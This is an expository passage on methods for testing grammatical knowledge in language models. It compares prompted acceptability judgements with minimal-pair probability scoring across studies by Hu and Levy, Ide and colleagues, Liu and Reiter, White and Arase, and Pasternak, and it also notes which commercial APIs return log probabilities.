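Hu and colleagues also noticed that people had pressed one of two keys while the models had answered freely. They repeated the test, giving the models the instructions that people had seen, and added GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The bias towards "yes" disappeared in every model except text-davinci-002. The two newer models matched the original labels more often than people did, but both davinci models stayed close to chance. Since text-davinci-003 lost its bias without getting much better at the task, the bias can't have been its only problem.

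In their reply, Leivada and colleagues complain that fewer than half of the sentences in the new test came from the original one, and that nobody had tested people on the pairs. They also found odd scoring, as when a model asked to answer C or N wrote "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" and Hu and colleagues counted this as a C. If such replies count as errors, people do better than the two davinci models, though GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 still do better than the davinci models too.

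Their best argument is that the jump to near-perfect scores may come as much from switching from single sentences to pairs as from using probabilities. When they classified single sentences by the models' probabilities, using the best threshold they found, they got about as many right as the models had when asked.

I think the first experiment is good evidence that these three models couldn't report judgements as people do, and the second is good evidence that the davinci models had learned most of the contrasts anyway. Neither result supports a general verdict on whether language models are "human-like", and the models are old. The dispute has continued with other material. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) uses pairs of grammatical sentences that differ only in how common the last two words are, to check how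 much of a difference in probability comes from rarity alone.

### What a question tests besides grammar

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, describe two ways to test whether a model prefers "are" to "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". A tester can compare the probabilities of the two words directly after that phrase, or can quote the phrase, ask "What word is most likely to come next?", and compare their probabilities after the question. A model that followed the instruction perfectly would give the same probabilities both times, but a real model may not.

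To answer, the model has to connect the question with the quoted words, work out what the question is about, and reply in the right format. A model that has learned agreement can still fail at any of these steps. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* imagines a model whose training text never included the word "grammatical". It would know just as much about sentence structure, but it couldn't answer the question.

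Hu and Levy measured the difference with six models: three versions of Flan-T5, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models. They used four tasks, each with a direct measurement and three wordings of a prompt:

| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| Predict the last word | A butterfly is a flying insect with four large *wings* |
| Choose the likelier word | The archer released the *arrow* / *interview* |
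| Judge one sentence | Is "Every child has studied" a good sentence of English? |
| Choose the better sentence | Every child *has* / *have* studied |

The direct measurement was nearly always at least as accurate as the prompts, and the few exceptions were in the first two tasks. The answers to prompts agreed less with the direct measurement as the task and the wording moved further from predicting the next word. On the grammar tasks, every model that did better than guessing was more accurate when the prompt included both sentences.

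Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a prompt can't establish that a model lacks a piece of grammar. They compare this with the linguists' distinction between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. The linguist Roni Katzir rejects the comparison. He argues that people can correct a slip if they have more time, but more time doesn't help a language model, so its errors reflect what it knows. However, a model can sometimes correct its errors when the prompt includes worked examples or lets it write out its reasoning first. These changes to the prompt don't alter the model's weights, so the first answer can't have reflected everything the model had learned.

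The models in this study were small or are now old. The disadvantage of prompts shrinks as models grow, according to later work by Hu and Frank cited in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026).

### Comparing the probability of "yes"

When Hu and Levy asked about single sentences, the model had to find "Yes" more probable than "No" for a good sentence, and the reverse for a bad one. A model with a bias towards "yes" does badly under this rule whatever it knows. Ide and colleagues put the same kind of question about each sentence in a pair, but then compare the two probabilities of "Yes":

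score(s) = P("Yes" given s) / (P("Yes" given s) + P("No" given s))

This is ranked scoring, as in the experiments on polarity items, so a model that would answer "yes" to both sentences can still get the pair right.

Ide and colleagues also tried a template, in which they put the sentence after the words "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable" and measured the probability of the whole text. The template points the model towards grammar without requiring an answer. They also used a more ordinary prompt, in which they presented both sentences, labelled A and B, and asked for the acceptable one. The results below are percentages of correct pairs, averaged over five wordings for every method except the plain sentence. The Chinese pairs come from CLiMP, a collection built like BLiMP.

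| Model | Language | Sentence alone | Template | A or B | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | English | 79.6 | 84.4 | 77.4 | 73.6 |
| The same, instruction-tuned | English | 77.1 | 83.5 | 81.9 | 88.9 |
| Qwen2-57B | English | 80.4 | 83.9 | 80.8 | 89.0 |
| The same, instruction-tuned | English | 79.7 | 80.1 | 82.5 | 86.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | Chinese | 83.2 | 85.7 | 68.0 | 76.3 |
| The same, instruction-tuned | Chinese | 80.4 | 82.9 | 69.2 | 76.9 |
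| Qwen2-57B | Chinese | 85.4 | 87.9 | 77.3 | 87.2 |
| The same, instruction-tuned | Chinese | 85.4 | 86.2 | 80.9 | 83.9 |

The template scored higher than the plain sentence for every model in both languages, including the models left out of the table. So the usual way of scoring minimal pairs underestimates what these models can distinguish, even compared with other methods that use only the probability of text. Comparing the probability of "Yes" gave the best English score for five of the six models, but in Chinese it scored lower than the plain sentence for five of the six.

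Sentence length in tokens may be part of the reason. The template method tended to fail when the acceptable sentence was the longer one, because every extra token lowers the sentence's total probability. The probability of "Yes" hardly depended on length. But length doesn't explain which constructions each method handled best. Comparing the probability of "Yes" worked better on subject-verb agreement and binding, and the template method worked better on ellipsis and quantifiers. A majority vote over three wordings of the yes-or-no question and two templates brought Qwen2's accuracy to 90.2% in English, above either method alone.

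Both methods did worse on pairs in which the bad sentence only rearranges the words of the good one, such as "What reports did Rose hate and James find?" and "What did Rose hate reports and James find?". Across models, the two methods averaged 71.6% on such pairs and 87.9% on the others. For people, the gap was much smaller, 83.1% against 89.7%. When several methods fail on the same pairs, the scoring rule is less likely to be the cause, so a shared failure is better evidence of a real weakness than a low score from one method.

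These results weaken Hu and Levy's general claim about prompts, though less than the best scores suggest. Asking a model to choose between A and B, the closest equivalent of their prompt, did worse than plain probability in all six Chinese tests and three of the six English ones. Ide and colleagues attribute some of this to the models' preference for one of the letters. A high "Yes" score for an instruction-tuned model is also weaker evidence if the tuning included questions about acceptability, because the model has then been trained on labels, as a CoLA classifier has.

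### Choosing between two sentences

Showing a model both sentences of a minimal pair at once prevents it from answering "yes" to everything. *Explain-then-Process* (2025) uses this format because its preliminary tests with single sentences produced mostly positive answers. It also varies which sentence comes first.

Qiu, Duan and Cai (2024), in *Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople*, tested ChatGPT on 148 phenomena from a collection of examples from *Linguistic Inquiry*, using two kinds of rating and a choice between sentences. Liu and Reiter (2026), in *Linguistically-Informed Evaluation of LLMs on Acceptability Judgments in a Forced-Choice Paradigm*, extended the choice task to five models. The collection covers 150 phenomena, but two are duplicates, which left 148 with eight pairs each. Liu and Reiter asked each model about every pair 50 times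 and compared its choices with those of 307 native speakers.

People chose the sentence that the linguists preferred about 93% of the time, and most of the models did so more often. Ellipsis was hardest for people, at about 80%, while every model did worst on binding, the rules for what words like "himself" can refer to.

Liu and Reiter also tested whether the models' scores were spread out like people's. They used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of scores would have to shift to match another, and is 0 when the two sets are identical. Llama 4 Maverick's scores were closest to people's, at 0.019. Claude Sonnet 4.5's were furthest, at 0.042, because they were close to 100% almost everywhere. Shortening the instructions, or calling the model a "participant" instead of a "linguist", changed the distances by at most 0.01.

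The distance ignores which phenomenon each score belongs to. If people scored 80% on ellipsis and 95% on binding, and a model scored the reverse, the distance would be 0. Correlations, which match scores by phenomenon, ranged from 0.63 for GPT-OSS to 0.92 for Llama, but they are based on only 11 types of phenomena.

The temperature setting may also have exaggerated the near-perfect scores. Liu and Reiter set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to 0.5. This squares the probabilities of the possible answers and rescales them to add up to 1. If a model answers without reasoning first, and gives the better sentence a probability of 0.80 and the other 0.20, it would choose the better one 94% of the time. Some of the difference between models and people may come from this setting.

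### What assistant training does to the probabilities

Instruction tuning, which turns a model into an assistant, had sharply lowered one model's score when White and Arase compared sentence probabilities. They also tried the "Yes" method on the same pairs, before and after tuning:

| Model | Sentence, before | Sentence, after | "Yes", before | "Yes", after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 77.4 | 58.9 | 81.1 | 88.3 |
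| Llama-3.1-70B | 75.3 | 76.4 | 82.7 | 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 76.6 | 75.2 | 85.9 | 87.2 |

The tuned Gemma has the worst result in the table by one method and the best by the other, which is good evidence that tuning disrupted the measurement rather than the model's knowledge of grammar. The template's hint about grammar raised the tuned Gemma's score only to 66.2%, so it did not undo most of the change.

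Small models can have the opposite problem. Gemma-4-E4B, without assistant training, scored 77.3% by sentence probability and 52.9% by the "Yes" method. Someone who only asked it questions would conclude that it knew almost no grammar.

Pasternak tested 17 assistants on a subtler contrast, the placement of emphasis. After "Who did Phil give a book to?", the answer "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is fine, while "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. There were 282 such pairs, with the emphasis marked by capitals, bold, italics or underlining. Comparing the probabilities of the two sentences in context did better than guessing for every model, and better than prompting for the smaller ones. But for the larger Gemma 4 models, asking which sentence was better was far more accurate, and the best reached 95.3%.

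Pasternak's explanation is that assistants rarely add emphasis unless someone has used it first, so both sentences are improbable for a reason unrelated to the contrast. When the sentences are in a prompt, it doesn't matter whether the model would write them. To test this, Pasternak replaced the usual formatting with random strings of punctuation. Scores generally fell, but they fell less for the choice between two sentences than for sentence probability. The choice between two sentences was now significantly ahead in 12 comparisons, up from 5.

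This supports the explanation, but the wide margin for Gemma 4 may also have another cause. White and Arase found that sentence probability also works badly for a tuned Gemma 4 on plain sentences with no emphasis. But they scored sentences outside a dialogue, while Pasternak scored them inside one, so the two effects may be different.

Asking about single sentences was the weakest method here, although it was the best in English for Ide and colleagues. Pasternak's scoring also cancels a general bias towards "yes", so that bias doesn't explain why the two results conflict. The contrasts differ, since both sentences in each of Pasternak's pairs are grammatical and only the context makes one odd.

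Pasternak also raises the possibility that prompts and probabilities measure different knowledge, likens the two to understanding and producing a sentence, and recommends testing both. In 2025, Song, Hu and Mahowald looked for signs that models use their own probabilities when they judge sentences, and found none. This is only weak evidence that models don't use them. But if they don't, asking a model for its judgement is not a more accurate way to measure what sentence probability measures.

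### Which services return probabilities

With many commercial models, researchers can only ask for a judgement in words. Scoring a minimal pair requires the log probability of every token in a sentence that the tester supplies, which these models don't provide. Hu and Levy report that OpenAI stopped providing these probabilities for one of its GPT-3.5 models two days before a conference accepted their paper in 2023.

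As of September 2026, OpenAI's developer reference still lists log probabilities, but only for text that the model writes. These are no use for scoring a given sentence, since the model won't normally write the ungrammatical version. They are enough for the "Yes" method, because the model writes the "Yes" or "No" itself. However, a thread on the company's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message that reasoning models do not support log probabilities. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer gets them from those two models by switching reasoning off.

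Other companies have offered less access to log probabilities. In September 2025, Anthropic's documentation for using Claude through OpenAI's software listed requests for them as ignored. On Google's forum, a developer reports in *Get logprobs at output token level* that Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected the same request.

Models with downloadable weights avoid the problem, because anyone who runs them can read every probability. That is why White and Arase and Pasternak could compare methods. For a closed model that returns no probabilities, a tester can ask the same question many times and count the answers, as Liu and Reiter did. They needed 59,200 questions per model to test 1,184 pairs with a single prompt. Doing the same for all of BLiMP would take more than three million questions per model.
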